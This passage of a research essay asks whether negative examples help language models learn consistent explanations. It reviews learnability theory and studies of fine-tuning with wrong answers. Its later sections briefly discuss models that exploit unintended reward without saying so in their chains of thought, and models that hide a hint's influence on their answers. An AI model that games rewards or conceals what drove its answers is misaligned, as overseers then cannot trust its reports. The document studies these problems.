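and there is one more candidate, $\mathbb{Z}$, which contains all the integers. Suppose the true language is $L_3$. A learner that guesses $\mathbb{Z}$ will never see a reason to change its mind, because every string in $L_3$ is also in $\mathbb{Z}$. A more cautious learner could guess the smallest candidate that fits, which is the one starting at the lowest number so far. It will settle on $L_3$ once −3 appears. But if the true language is $\mathbb{Z}$, lower numbers keep appearing and its guess never stops changing.

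No strategy works for the whole family. We can show any learner 0, 1, 2 and so on until it guesses $L_0$, which it must eventually do, or it would fail when $L_0$ is the true language. We then show it −1 and continue upwards until it guesses $L_1$, then show it −2, and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, it fails on that $L_n$. Otherwise, the stream lists every integer, so the true language is $\mathbb{Z}$, and the learner fails because it never settles on a guess.

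As Johnson (2004) explains in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, the same argument works for any infinite chain of ever larger languages together with their union. The complexity of each language doesn't matter. Any single language on its own is learnable, since a learner could always guess it.

Labelled negatives remove the difficulty. If the learner is told that −3 belongs to the language and −4 does not, only $L_3$ is left. More generally, suppose every possible string eventually appears with a label saying whether it belongs. The learner can then guess the first candidate on its list that agrees with all the labels so far. Any wrong candidate earlier in the list disagrees with the true language about some string, and the label on that string rules it out. This works for every countable list (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). With positives alone, the same procedure gets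 stuck on a wrong guess if a larger language that contains the true one comes earlier in the list.

### When positives are enough

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which families a learner can identify from positives. Each candidate $L$ needs a "tell-tale", a finite set $T \subseteq L$ such that no candidate $L'$ satisfies

$$T \subseteq L' \subsetneq L.$$

Once the learner has seen all of $T$, it can guess $L$ without the risk that a smaller candidate is the true one. For $L_3$, {−3} is enough, because every candidate that contains −3 contains all of $L_3$. But $\mathbb{Z}$ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers fits inside some $L_n$. The family would be learnable from positive examples alone if $\mathbb{Z}$ were removed.

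The multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on form another learnable family. The tell-tale for the multiples of 6 is {6}, because any candidate containing 6 contains all multiples of 6. Whether a learner needs negative examples therefore depends on which other candidates it has to consider, and a family with infinitely many nested candidates can sometimes be learned from positive examples alone.

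### Writing valid strings and recognising invalid ones

Kleinberg and Mullainathan keep Gold's setting but change the goal. The learner has to output a new string at each step instead of naming the language, and from some point on all its outputs must belong to the true language. This is easy with the integers. After seeing 5, the learner can output 6, 7, 8 and so on, skipping any it has already seen, because every candidate language that contains 5 also contains those numbers. It can do this without determining whether the language is $L_3$ or $\mathbb{Z}$.

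"Language Generation in the Limit" (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves that if the true language is on a countable list of infinite languages, a learner shown its strings one by one, with no negative examples, can eventually output only new strings that belong to it. At step $t$, the learner looks at the first $t$ candidates and discards any that lack a string it has seen. A remaining candidate is "critical" if it is a subset of every remaining candidate earlier in the list. The true language eventually becomes critical and stays so, because each earlier candidate that doesn't contain it will lack some string that appears. The learner outputs a new string from the last critical candidate. Since each critical candidate is a subset of the ones before it, the last one is by then either the true language or a subset of it.

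The learner may give up variety, with its outputs coming from an ever narrower part of the language, and it can't determine when it has stopped producing invalid ones. Allowing some errors doesn't always help, since *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some families of languages, no amount of invalid output allows more variety.

Recognising invalid strings is as hard as identifying the language, as Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They treat each candidate language as a possible world and its strings as the statements true in that world. A detector receives true statements from the actual world and can check whether a language model would output any given statement. The detector must eventually determine correctly whether all the model's outputs are true.

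A detector that can identify the true language can check each of the model's outputs against it. Conversely, a learner can use a working detector to identify the true language. It runs the detector on each candidate language as though that candidate were the model's set of outputs. The detector will eventually flag any candidate that contains a false statement, and the examples will eventually rule out any candidate that lacks a true one. The learner then guesses the first candidate that passes both tests. Detection from positive examples is therefore possible for exactly the families of languages that meet Angluin's condition.

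For instance, a model that outputs every integer is error-free exactly when the true language is $\mathbb{Z}$, and positive examples alone cannot determine whether it is. With labelled negatives, detection is possible for every countable list of candidate languages. The detector reports an error as soon as it finds a statement labelled false that the model would output.

Reliable detection requires explicit negative examples only for families of languages that fail Angluin's condition, although Karbasi and colleagues conclude that it requires them in general. They also say detection is impossible for the family of multiples, but this seems to be a slip, because each language in that family has a tell-tale.

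A model that explains its verdicts has to write consistent explanations, which is closer to generation than to detection. It doesn't have to judge those explanations itself. In their experiments, for example, Admoni and colleagues used an attribution score to pick out the better ones. Taken at face value, the theory gives some support to imitation, because it proves that valid outputs can be learned from valid examples.

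But a model also has to respond to the prompt it gets, so it can't always choose the safest outputs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example of two candidate languages that both contain every string starting with "a". Among strings starting with "b", the first language contains those of odd length and the second those of even length. A learner that has seen only strings starting with "a" can't know how to continue from "b", however many it has seen. Similarly, examples of good explanations for one kind of hotel review may not settle what counts as a good explanation for another.

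Without prompts, a learner with finitely many candidates can generate correctly after seeing a number of distinct examples fixed in advance. The example shows that this guarantee fails with prompts, even for two candidates. The learner can still succeed in the limit, because a string starting with "b" must eventually appear.

### Absence as evidence

If a learner has seen thousands of examples and none was below −3, it seems reasonable to conclude that lower numbers don't belong. Linguists call such an absence indirect negative evidence. A Bayesian learner, which weighs each candidate rule by how well it predicts the data, draws this conclusion automatically.

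To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the integers run only from −100 to 100 and each example is a random draw from the true language. A language with $|L|$ members gives each member probability $1/|L|$, so the probability of $k$ examples that all belong to it is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_k \mid L) = \frac{1}{|L|^k}.$$

Each example therefore makes smaller languages that fit the data more probable relative to larger ones, which psychologists call the size principle. $L_3$ now has 104 members and the full set has 201. After ten examples, none below −3, the data favour $L_3$ over the full set by $(201/104)^{10}$, or about 730 to 1, even though nobody has labelled anything as wrong.

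The evidence is much weaker when the candidates are nearly the same. $L_4$ has 105 members, so ten examples favour $L_3$ over $L_4$ by only 1.1 to 1. It takes about 240 examples to reach 10 to 1, whereas a single label marking −4 as a non-member would rule out $L_4$. Negative examples are most useful when good and bad outputs differ in something rare or subtle.

Johnson points out that Gold's theorem covers every learner, including one that treats absence as evidence by switching to a smaller language after 1,000 examples without a string that only the larger one contains. The Bayesian learner does better because it knows how likely each string is under each candidate, and because the examples really are random draws. Random draws don't help without that knowledge. Karbasi and colleagues note that their results carry over to randomly drawn data, and if the distribution is unknown, −3 could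 be so rare that its absence is weak evidence.

In SFT, a text's absence from the training data also counts as evidence against it, because making the examples more likely makes other text less likely. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, text that never occurs would end up with a probability of zero.

Real datasets, though, also leave out nearly all good explanations. A model trained on 7,600 explanations has to lower the probability of inconsistent explanations without also lowering the probability of the many consistent ones it hasn't seen. The loss on the training examples doesn't distinguish between these two groups, so the result depends on how the model generalises.

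### What preference pairs add

Preference pairs carry less information than labelled negatives because they indicate only that one response is better than another. Both responses could be good, as when Razin and colleagues paired one refusal with another, or bad, as in many of the Mistral pairs that Zhao and Daumé used.

In the integer family, suppose larger numbers are always better and a number is acceptable if it belongs to the true language. Every preference pair then ranks the larger number above the smaller one, whether the true language is $L_3$ or $L_{50}$, so a model could not learn where the language starts from any number of such pairs. But a model that learned the ranking could still produce acceptable numbers by writing larger ones. Similarly, a developer who wants explanations to be as consistent as possible may not need to know where inconsistency begins.

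A pair with one valid and one invalid response gives the learner a positive and a negative example, if it knows which is which. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs where the learner doesn't know. If the language is either the even or the odd numbers, a single positive example identifies it, but the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on fit both. Learners can identify strictly fewer families of languages from such pairs than from positive examples, so a preference pair gets much of its value from the label showing which response is valid.

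Pairs can still have an advantage when the data contain errors. Suppose each candidate contains every string except one. If a stream of positives may include a single wrong example, it could list every string, leaving the learner no way to identify the missing one. In a stream of pairs, every correct pair contains the missing string, so the learner can find it by choosing the string that the fewest pairs leave out. Li and colleagues prove that this works for any finite number of wrong pairs. Consistency scores are noisy, so this robustness might matter, although preference pairs, unlike theirs, mark which item is preferred.

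### From infinite streams to fine-tuning

Read literally, Gold's impossibility result does not apply to fine-tuning a language model, because a model has a finite number of possible settings. With 8 billion 16-bit parameters, it has at most $2^{128\text{ billion}}$. Every finite family meets Angluin's condition, so if one of those settings represents the right rule, some learner could identify that rule from positive examples in the limit.

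The remaining question is how many examples it would take. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that even with two candidates, all strings and the strings of even length, no fixed number of positives is enough in the worst case, because any number of examples could all have even length. Real training examples aren't chosen by an adversary, and pretraining gives a model strong tendencies to generalise in some ways rather than others. Given those tendencies, a few hundred good examples could be enough or a million might be too few, and the theorems don't determine which.

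The positive results are no easier to apply. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an algorithm can generate valid strings, but their algorithm searches through a list of candidates, which SFT doesn't do. The guarantee for labelled negatives assumes that every invalid string eventually appears with its label, while DPO typically uses one rejected explanation per question. The theorems also assume that each string is either valid or invalid and that this never changes, but consistency is a matter of degree, and an explanation's score can change as the model trains.

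The theorems make it plausible that negative examples would help with explanations. A model could learn to cite anything in the hotel review that sounds relevant to the verdict. A stricter rule is to cite only things that also count against the opposite verdict. Every explanation that follows the stricter rule also follows the looser one, so good examples can never contradict the looser rule, but one explanation that cites "a lot of positive language" and is marked as bad would.

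That doesn't prove that a model needs negative examples to become consistent. With only these two rules, a learner that starts with the stricter one and drops it only if an example violates it would succeed from positive examples alone. Gold's theorem also doesn't explain why SFT made explanations less consistent on ECQA. Learning too loose a rule would have left them about as consistent as before.

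## How much do the negative examples themselves contribute?

The most direct way to measure how much the negative examples contribute is to change them and keep the positive ones fixed. Several groups have done this, but nearly all measured whether the model's answers were correct, which is a property of the output. Their results are good evidence about negative examples in general but only indirect evidence about explanations.

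### Subtracting a model trained on wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, separated the two kinds of example by training two versions of the same model. One version went through SFT on questions with correct answers. The other went through SFT on questions with wrong answers, so it learned to make wrong answers more likely. To answer a multiple-choice question $q$, they gave each option $a$ the score

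$$\log P^{+}(a \mid q) - \log P^{-}(a \mid q),$$

where $P^{+}$ comes from the first version and $P^{-}$ from the second, and picked the highest.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B picked the right option 60% of the time before training and 66% after SFT on correct answers. Subtracting the second version's score raised accuracy to 81%. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which took only eight training steps and added nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. Using the original model as $P^{+}$ worked about as well, so the positive examples were hardly needed.

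A hundred wrong answers can't contain the facts needed for the test questions, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that those facts were already in the model. SFT on correct answers had made those answers more likely but barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. Training on wrong answers made plausible wrong answers much more likely and correct ones less likely, although the fine-tuning data contained no correct answers.

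They also varied the kind of wrong answer. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", where the answer is table salt, a near miss is "salt water", one of the question's other options. An irrelevant answer is "reduce the energy requirements", which comes from a different science question. An unrelated answer is "is playing the piano", which comes from HellaSwag, a benchmark about completing everyday descriptions. Near misses helped most, but even unrelated answers gave 70%, four points more than SFT alone.

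That is strange, because learning that "is playing the piano" is not a compound doesn't help anyone choose between table salt and salt water. The likely reason is that some phrases are probable whatever the question. Suppose the first version gives "salt water" a probability of 0.03 and "table salt" 0.02, so it picks the wrong one. A model that ignored the question might give them 0.003 and 0.001, because "salt water" is the commoner phrase. The ratios are then 10 and 20, and "table salt" wins. A model trained on answers that have nothing to do with their questions should learn to ignore the question, so the score becomes roughly

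$$\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(a),$$

which measures how much the question raises the answer's probability.

If this is right, about 4 of the 15 points gained from negative examples come from correcting for common phrases, and only the other 11 depend on the wrong answers being plausible. An easy check would be to subtract the log-probability that the original model gives each option without the question. If that also gave about 70%, this part of the gain would not need negative examples.

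Some of the other 11 points may also have little to do with knowledge. Exam writers may write wrong options in a recognisable style, which a model could pick up from a few hundred examples. On HellaSwag, subtracting the second version raised accuracy from 85% to 96%. But a language model wrote that benchmark's wrong endings, so the second version may have learned to spot machine-written text.

The method also can't easily generate text, as Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge. It rates existing answers, so it is closer to detecting errors than to avoiding them. Negative examples have a stronger theoretical advantage for detection than for generation, and the 15-point gain may be weak evidence of how much they would help a model write better explanations.

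### Training only on failures

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested models that do write their own solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL on 7,500 maths problems, sampling eight solutions to each. One run reinforced only the correct solutions and another penalised only the wrong ones. On the test problems, they measured how often the model was right on one attempt, and how often at least one of 256 attempts was right:

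| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| GRPO, using both | 76.3% | 95.5% |

Training only on failures nearly matched GRPO's first-attempt accuracy. Training only on successes also improved first-attempt accuracy, but the model solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than it had before training. On two sets of competition problems, training on successes was slightly better than training on failures for a single attempt and clearly worse for 256. With a second model, Qwen3-4B, training on failures raised accuracy to 94.0%, while training on successes brought no improvement.

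Zhu and colleagues' explanation amounts to squeezing, but squeezing helps here because the model's next-best guess is often good. Even before training, the model could solve almost every problem given enough attempts.

There is a puzzle in the result, though. Let $P$ be the probability that the model solves a problem. Reinforcing correct solutions raises $P$, and penalising wrong ones lowers $1-P$, which is the same thing:

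$$-\nabla_\theta (1-P) = \nabla_\theta P.$$

Averaged over everything the model might write, the two kinds of training therefore push the model in exactly the same direction. In the three-output example, if only the consistent explanation counts as correct, both change the logits by +0.16, −0.02 and −0.14. So, on average, training on failures can't lead to an improvement that training on successes would miss.

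The difference must come from something the average leaves out, possibly the problems the model can already solve. If all eight solutions are correct, training on failures does nothing, but training on successes still reinforces those eight solutions. These updates cancel on average but not within a single batch, and over repeated passes they could concentrate probability on a few solutions. This fits the finding that the success-only model's output quickly became less varied. Zhu and colleagues also divide each update by the solution's length, which breaks the exact equality if wrong solutions tend to be longer.

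Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training only on failures. Adding the correct solutions at a tenth of the weight prevented this, and the model then solved 76.6% of problems in one attempt and 96.7% within 256. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are unusually good at maths for their size.

Penalising failures works only if the model's other likely outputs are better, which may not be true of explanations. In Zhao and Daumé's experiments, even Mistral's best explanations counted against its verdict on average. Penalising its worst ones might just have made other bad explanations more likely.

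### Failed searches

Ni and colleagues' unlikelihood penalty on failed puzzle solutions only slightly improved the solutions that models wrote directly. It had a larger effect when the model was part of a search, proposing possible next steps and judging whether each partial solution could still succeed. Ni and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to reach a target, using a low learning rate so that fine-tuning did not destroy the model's ability to search. The penalty left the success rate for direct solutions unchanged at 24.7%, but raised it from 22.2% to 28.6% with one search method, Tree-of-Thought, and from 17.5% to 28.9% with another, RAP.

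As with Hamdan and Yuret's scoring method, the negative examples seem to have helped more with judging solutions than with writing them, but the evidence is mixed. On a related puzzle, the penalty raised the success rate with RAP from 27.7% to 33.7% but lowered it with Tree-of-Thought from 30.7% to 24%. In early experiments with Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model, the penalty improved little on SFT.

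The penalty also seems too weak to have had such a large effect. Its weight, $\alpha$, was 0.0001 in these runs. Under the published formula, a failed solution with a probability of one half would affect training about 10,000 times less than a correct one. The penalty could be stronger if the code applies it to each token.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Penalising a whole failed solution also penalises its good steps. Setlur, Garg and colleagues proposed a way to find the bad step (*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, 2024).

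They first showed that a model can learn bad habits from correct solutions. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions worked as well as doubling the number of problems written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But adding more of these solutions eventually stopped helping, and on grade-school problems it made the model worse. The researchers had checked only the final answers, so some solutions contained wrong or irrelevant steps. When they deliberately added more such steps, the trained model did worse than the model that had written the solutions. They attribute this to causal confusion, the problem de Haan and colleagues described in driving.

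Ordinary DPO, which paired correct solutions with wrong ones, did not improve on SFT. Setlur and colleagues therefore estimated how much each step of a wrong solution had hurt. After each step $i$, they had the model complete the solution several times to estimate $Q_i$, the chance that at least one of five completions would be right. If a single completion succeeds with probability $p_i$, then

$$Q_i = 1-(1-p_i)^5, \qquad A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1},$$

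where $A_i$ is the step's advantage, the same term that RL uses. Suppose $p_i$ is 0.60 after the first step, 0.55 after the second and 0.05 after the third. The values of $Q_i$ are then about 0.99, 0.98 and 0.23. The second step did almost no harm, while the third has an advantage of about −0.76 and is clearly where the solution failed.

They then cut off the wrong solution after its worst step and used the shortened version as the rejected response. DPO on these pairs worked as well as SFT on eight times as many problems. Both versions of DPO contrasted correct solutions with wrong ones, so the gain seems to come largely from choosing where the rejected text ends.

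Setlur and colleagues also prove that DPO is equivalent to RL that weights each step based on its advantage, if the two responses in a pair are identical up to the step in question. Most of their experiments didn't meet that condition, because they paired a shortened wrong solution with a complete correct one that might have started differently. The theorem therefore motivates the method more than it explains the results.

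### Wrong but convincing

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, used RL to train a model to be convincingly wrong. It earned the highest rewards for well-formatted solutions that reached a wrong answer but still impressed a reward model trained to recognise good maths. They used its output as the rejected responses in DPO, with the target model's own correct solutions as the chosen ones. The target models had already been through ordinary RL. The average scores on seven benchmarks, mostly maths, were:

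| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RL only | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Then DPO with ordinary failures | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Then DPO with convincing failures | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |
| Then SFT on wrong solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |

(The published averages are an eighth lower, apparently because Di and colleagues divided the sum of seven scores by eight.)

Only convincing failures improved on RL, and by just 0.3 to 0.6 points. Di and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.03%, which is hard to reconcile with these scores. They highlight a rise from 11.0% to 14.7% on one competition, but it has only 30 problems. With ten attempts at each, that is 11 more correct answers out of 300. They give no margins of error.

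A better test of plausibility comes from runs with parts of the reward removed and DPO applied directly to Qwen2.5-7B, without RL first. The model averaged 33.3 on five maths benchmarks before DPO and 34.5 after DPO with convincing failures. Without the reward for scoring well with the reward model, the average was 32.3, so less convincing failures left the model slightly worse than before DPO. Without the reward for being wrong, the average was 27.0, presumably because many of the rejected solutions were then correct.

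### Copying wrong reasoning

Setlur and colleagues had dismissed SFT on wrong solutions because it would encourage the model to make more errors. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, tried it and got a surprising result. They collected solutions to maths problems from Qwen3-8B and sorted them by whether the final answer matched the reference answer. They then trained five smaller and larger models to copy only the correct solutions, only the wrong ones or an equal mix. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average scores were:

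| Solutions copied | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 41.0 | 44.5 |
| Correct | 53.5 | 51.4 |
| Wrong | 53.5 | 66.2 |
| Both | 52.7 | 65.6 |

Copying wrong solutions worked just as well for maths. In general reasoning, which was outside the training domain, it did better by an average of 12 points across the five models.

Tian and colleagues argue that wrong solutions contain a lot of sound reasoning and are more varied than correct ones, so models are less likely to overfit to them. In one example, Qwen3-8B reads each grid line on a graph as 40 miles instead of 20. It gets twice the correct average speed, but the rest of its reasoning is sound.

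But many of the "wrong" solutions may not have been wrong. Tian and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the errors in 3,660 of the maths solutions, and it attributed 2,599 of them (71%) to grading, meaning that the reference answer was incorrect or the grader had misread a correct answer. They also ran the experiment with solutions to MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, where the equivalent figure was 23%. Copying wrong MMLU solutions beat copying correct ones by an average of just 2 points on maths, which was outside the training domain, and two of the five models did slightly better with correct solutions. The benefit was therefore much larger with the maths solutions, fewer of which were really wrong.

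The wrong solutions may also have helped partly because they came from harder problems. Models tend to fail on harder problems, and Tian and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions but don't say that they matched them by problem. Copying wrong solutions could also have helped partly by teaching models to answer in more formats. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.47% on a multiple-choice benchmark where guessing would give about 10%, so it must usually have failed to give an answer that the grader could read.

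Di and colleagues' results for SFT on wrong solutions give Tian and colleagues limited support. The overall average fell for all three models, but two of the models improved their average on the two benchmarks outside maths, by 1.2 and 2.3 points. There was no matching run with correct solutions.

Tian and colleagues never tried penalising the same solutions, so their results don't prove that penalising wrong reasoning is a mistake. But the results do complicate the idea that negative examples help because training makes them less likely. If most of a wrong solution is worth copying, penalising all of it lowers the probability of a lot of good text. The benefit would then have to come from penalising the few wrong steps, as in Setlur and colleagues' account. Ren and Sutherland's remedy for squeezing is also consistent with this, because it trains the model to copy the rejected responses before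 penalising them.

The same problem could arise with explanations. A final answer is a crude label for the reasoning behind it, and a consistency score is a noisy label for an explanation. The lowest-scoring of five explanations may be nearly as good as the others, and most of its sentences may be worth keeping.

### What makes a negative example useful?

Of the properties that might make a negative example useful, plausibility has the best support. It mattered in Hamdan and Yuret's comparison of wrong answers and in Di and colleagues' changes to the reward, although the second effect was small. This is encouraging for training on explanations, because inconsistent explanations are usually plausible already. For example, GPT-4's appeal to "a lot of positive language" is a near miss that did not have to be constructed deliberately.

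A negative example that closely matches the positive one can help or hurt. If the rejected response differs from the chosen one only at the bad step, it's clear what to avoid. But Razin and colleagues found that when a model represents the two responses similarly, DPO can make both less likely. Setlur and colleagues report that pairing solutions that differed as much as possible, as Pal and colleagues had suggested, worked somewhat better than ordinary pairing but not as well as finding the bad step. A close match probably helps only if the training also isolates the part that matters. For an explanation, that might mean changing only the phrase that doesn't support the verdict.

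There is less evidence that the errors need to be the model's own. In theory, using the model's own errors should help by limiting squeezing. Zhu et al. and Setlur et al. both used such errors, but neither compared them with equally plausible errors from other sources. Hamdan and Yuret got good results with wrong answers written by exam writers, and Di et al. used one model's convincing failures to train three other models.

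Nobody seems to have varied the negatives in this way for explanations. Admoni et al. and Sun et al. always used the lowest-scoring explanation as the rejected one. A simple experiment would keep the chosen explanations the same and replace the rejected ones with either the second-best explanation for the same question or an explanation of a different question. If an explanation of a different question worked as well as the lowest-scoring one, the improvement could not come from learning what makes an explanation inconsistent.

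## Can imitation work if the relation is written into the data?

A training example with one answer and one explanation doesn't show whether the two are connected. A developer can fix this without marking any text as bad, by building training data from the model's answers to several related inputs. The model can then copy the connection. Several research groups have trained models this way and report better explanations. Their results are the strongest argument that negative examples are unnecessary.

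A developer can keep an explanation fixed and write answers to other questions so that they agree with it, which trains the model to behave as it explains. The developer can also keep the model's answers fixed and write explanations that fit them, which trains the model to describe how it already behaves.

### Answers written to fit an explanation

In 2024, Chen and colleagues introduced explanation-consistency fine-tuning, which keeps an explanation fixed while varying the question. The method starts with a question and an explanation, such as "Can sparrows fly?" and "all birds can fly". GPT-4 writes follow-up questions that the explanation should settle, such as whether penguins can fly. Claude 2 then answers them, with instructions to stay consistent with the original explanation. Chen and colleagues used SFT to train a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the resulting questions, explanations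 and answers.

A model that cites "all birds can fly" only when it is convenient could fit the sparrow example alone. Adding the penguin example makes such selective use harder, because the model must also apply the principle where it is inconvenient. SFT still scores the two texts separately, so the loss doesn't compare them, and the model has to learn the connection by generalising across examples.

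To measure consistency, Chen and colleagues had a language model read each explanation and predict the trained model's answers to follow-up questions. On the four datasets used for training, the share of correct predictions rose from 66.7% to 73.3%. On seven other datasets it rose from 76.1% to 79.4%, and every dataset improved. On rephrasings of the original questions, the average rose from 73.7% to 77.1%. They say that every dataset improved here too, but in their results BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 73.9% to 72.3%, a drop small enough to be noise.

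Some of the improvement may come from copying stronger models. When Llama 2 wrote all of its own training data for one dataset, StrategyQA, consistency rose by 4.4% in relative terms instead of 10.3%, and accuracy fell by 5.4%. The consistency gains on the seven unseen datasets were also uneven, at about 6% on questions the model answered correctly and only about 1% on the rest.

A bigger limitation is that this method makes explanations and answers agree without checking how the model reached its original answer. The paper's example of a consistent training answer is that penguins can fly because all birds can. In another example, about which of two Marvel films came out first, the explanation barely changed during training, but its consistency score rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because the model had started answering the related questions differently. This consistency is useful for anyone who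 wants a predictable model, but it isn't evidence that a model can learn to report decisions it already makes.

### Explanations written to fit the model

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, started from the model's decisions, using feature attribution to construct one-word explanations that were likely to be faithful. They then continued training instruction-tuned models on these explanations. Faithfulness improved on all three classification tasks and in all three explanation styles they tried. Training in one style helped with the others, and there were signs of improvement on longer explanations and unseen tasks.

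On ECQA, by contrast, SFT made explanations less consistent. Admoni and colleagues had used attribution only to choose among explanations the model had already written, and even the best of those had a fairly loose connection to its decisions. Doi and colleagues used attribution to write the explanation, which should make the connection much tighter. A one-word explanation also leaves almost no room for stock phrases that SFT might strengthen. Either difference could explain why imitation helped in one study and hurt in the other. However, explanations written from attribution are only as faithful as the attribution method.

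Other researchers have used cues, where the correct explanation is easier to establish. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced verbalisation fine-tuning (VFT) as a step before RL. Models trained with RL can exploit unintended ways of earning reward without mentioning this in their chains of thought. VFT trains a model to admit when a cue has influenced it, and the researchers tested whether it still did so when later RL rewarded it for following new cues. As Hase and Potts describe the method, a language model rewrites chains of thought that omit a cue's influence, and SFT then trains on the rewritten versions, with no negative examples.

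### Counterfactual simulation training

Hase and Potts built on this idea with counterfactual simulation training (CST), which does include a penalty on bad reasoning. It has five steps:

1. **Create pairs of questions.** In the cue version, one question contains a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and the other is the same question without it. In the generic version, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least".
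2. **Run the model on both.** It writes a chain of thought and an answer each time.
3. **Test the reasoning.** Another model, the simulator, reads the first question with its reasoning and answer, then predicts the answer to the second question. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. **Rewrite reasoning that fails.** An untrained copy of the model tries up to ten times to write a version that lets the simulator predict correctly. This becomes a positive example and the original becomes a negative one.
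5. **Train on both.** SFT raises the probability of the positive examples, and an unlikelihood penalty applies to the negative ones. The process then repeats for up to six rounds.

When a cue has changed the model's answer, the rewriting prompt calls for reasoning that first argues for the answer the model gives without the cue, then states that the model is changing its answer because of the cue. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before CST, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b noted her opinion and answered that it wasn't wrong because eating the donut was minor. It didn't admit that her opinion had influenced the answer. After CST, it argued that eating the donut was wrong, then said it would adjust its answer to match her view.

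Hase and Potts measure success on cues with the G-mean, which combines two rates:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})}.$$

Recall is the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator correctly identifies. The false positive rate is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly attributes to the cue. If a model's reasoning always attributed the answer to the cue, recall would be perfect, but every uninfluenced answer would be a false positive, so the G-mean would be zero. The G-mean would also be zero if the reasoning never gave the simulator any sign of the cue's influence. A high score therefore requires reasoning that lets the simulator distinguish influenced answers from uninfluenced ones.

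CST raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by about 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. A simulator given only the answers did not improve, so the gains came from the reasoning. On SNLI, a set of logical entailment problems, recall rose from 12% to 87% while the false positive rate stayed below 3%. Those figures imply a G-mean gain of at least 57 points, which is more than the largest gain Hase and Potts report. The SNLI figures may therefore come from a different run or way of averaging. Describing the test in a prompt to another model, Qwen3-235B, raised its G-mean by 11 points, while CST raised it by 36.

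The model also learned to admit the influence of cues it had not seen in training, and a smaller model trained on MMLU improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets. But CST barely helped with dissuading cues, which mark an option as wrong instead of right. Training on these cues raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean on new questions only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for persuading cues. The model fitted the dissuading training examples perfectly but didn't generalise from them. CST already penalises unfaithful reasoning, so a lack of negative examples can't easily explain this failure.

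The gains on generic questions were also small, about 2 points of simulator accuracy, and some did not come from the reasoning. On ethical judgments from one dataset and on legal questions, the simulator improved because the model's answers became easier to predict. The reasoning became more helpful only on SNLI, where the advantage of reading it grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points, and on questions about justice, where it grew from 1.5 to 3 points. On MMLU, simulator accuracy fell slightly. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between the cue and generic settings, so a model trained to report the influence of hints did not become generally better at explaining its answers.

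### How much of this comes from the penalty?

Hase and Potts found CST more effective than a version trained only on positive examples. But that version also dropped the extra weight CST gives to reasoning that corrects or misleads the simulator, so the result doesn't by itself show that the negative examples matter.

That weighting could explain the simpler version's worse result even if the penalty did nothing. Reasoning gets a weight of 5 when it corrects the simulator, which mostly happens when a cue has changed the answer. On MMLU, the training cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answer about 35% of the time. If the remaining examples have a weight of 1, the weighting raises these influenced cases from 35% to about 73% of the positive training on cued questions. The simpler version therefore had much less training on admitting influence.

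Another clue is that the strength of the penalty hardly mattered. The published loss for a positive example with reasoning $r^+$ and answer $y^+$, and a negative one with $r^-$ and $y^-$, is

$$L = -R \log p_\theta(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - \lambda R \log\big(1 - p_\theta(r^-, y^- \mid x)\big),$$

apart from a small constant that prevents numerical errors. Here $R$ is the weight and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In early experiments, Hase and Potts saw little difference between $\lambda$ values of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

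One possible reason is that the formula applies the penalty to the probability of the whole text, so the penalty nearly vanishes on long texts. Before training, the average chain of thought had 137 words, or perhaps 180 tokens. If each token had probability 0.95, the penalty on a text of that length would be about 10,000 times weaker than plain descent. Some of the original chains of thought were much shorter, though, and on a 30-token text the penalty would be only about four times weaker.

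If the training code follows the published formula, CST is therefore close to weighted imitation for most of its examples. If the code instead applies the penalty to each token, the negative examples could contribute much more. A run with $\lambda = 0$ and everything else unchanged would show how much they contribute.

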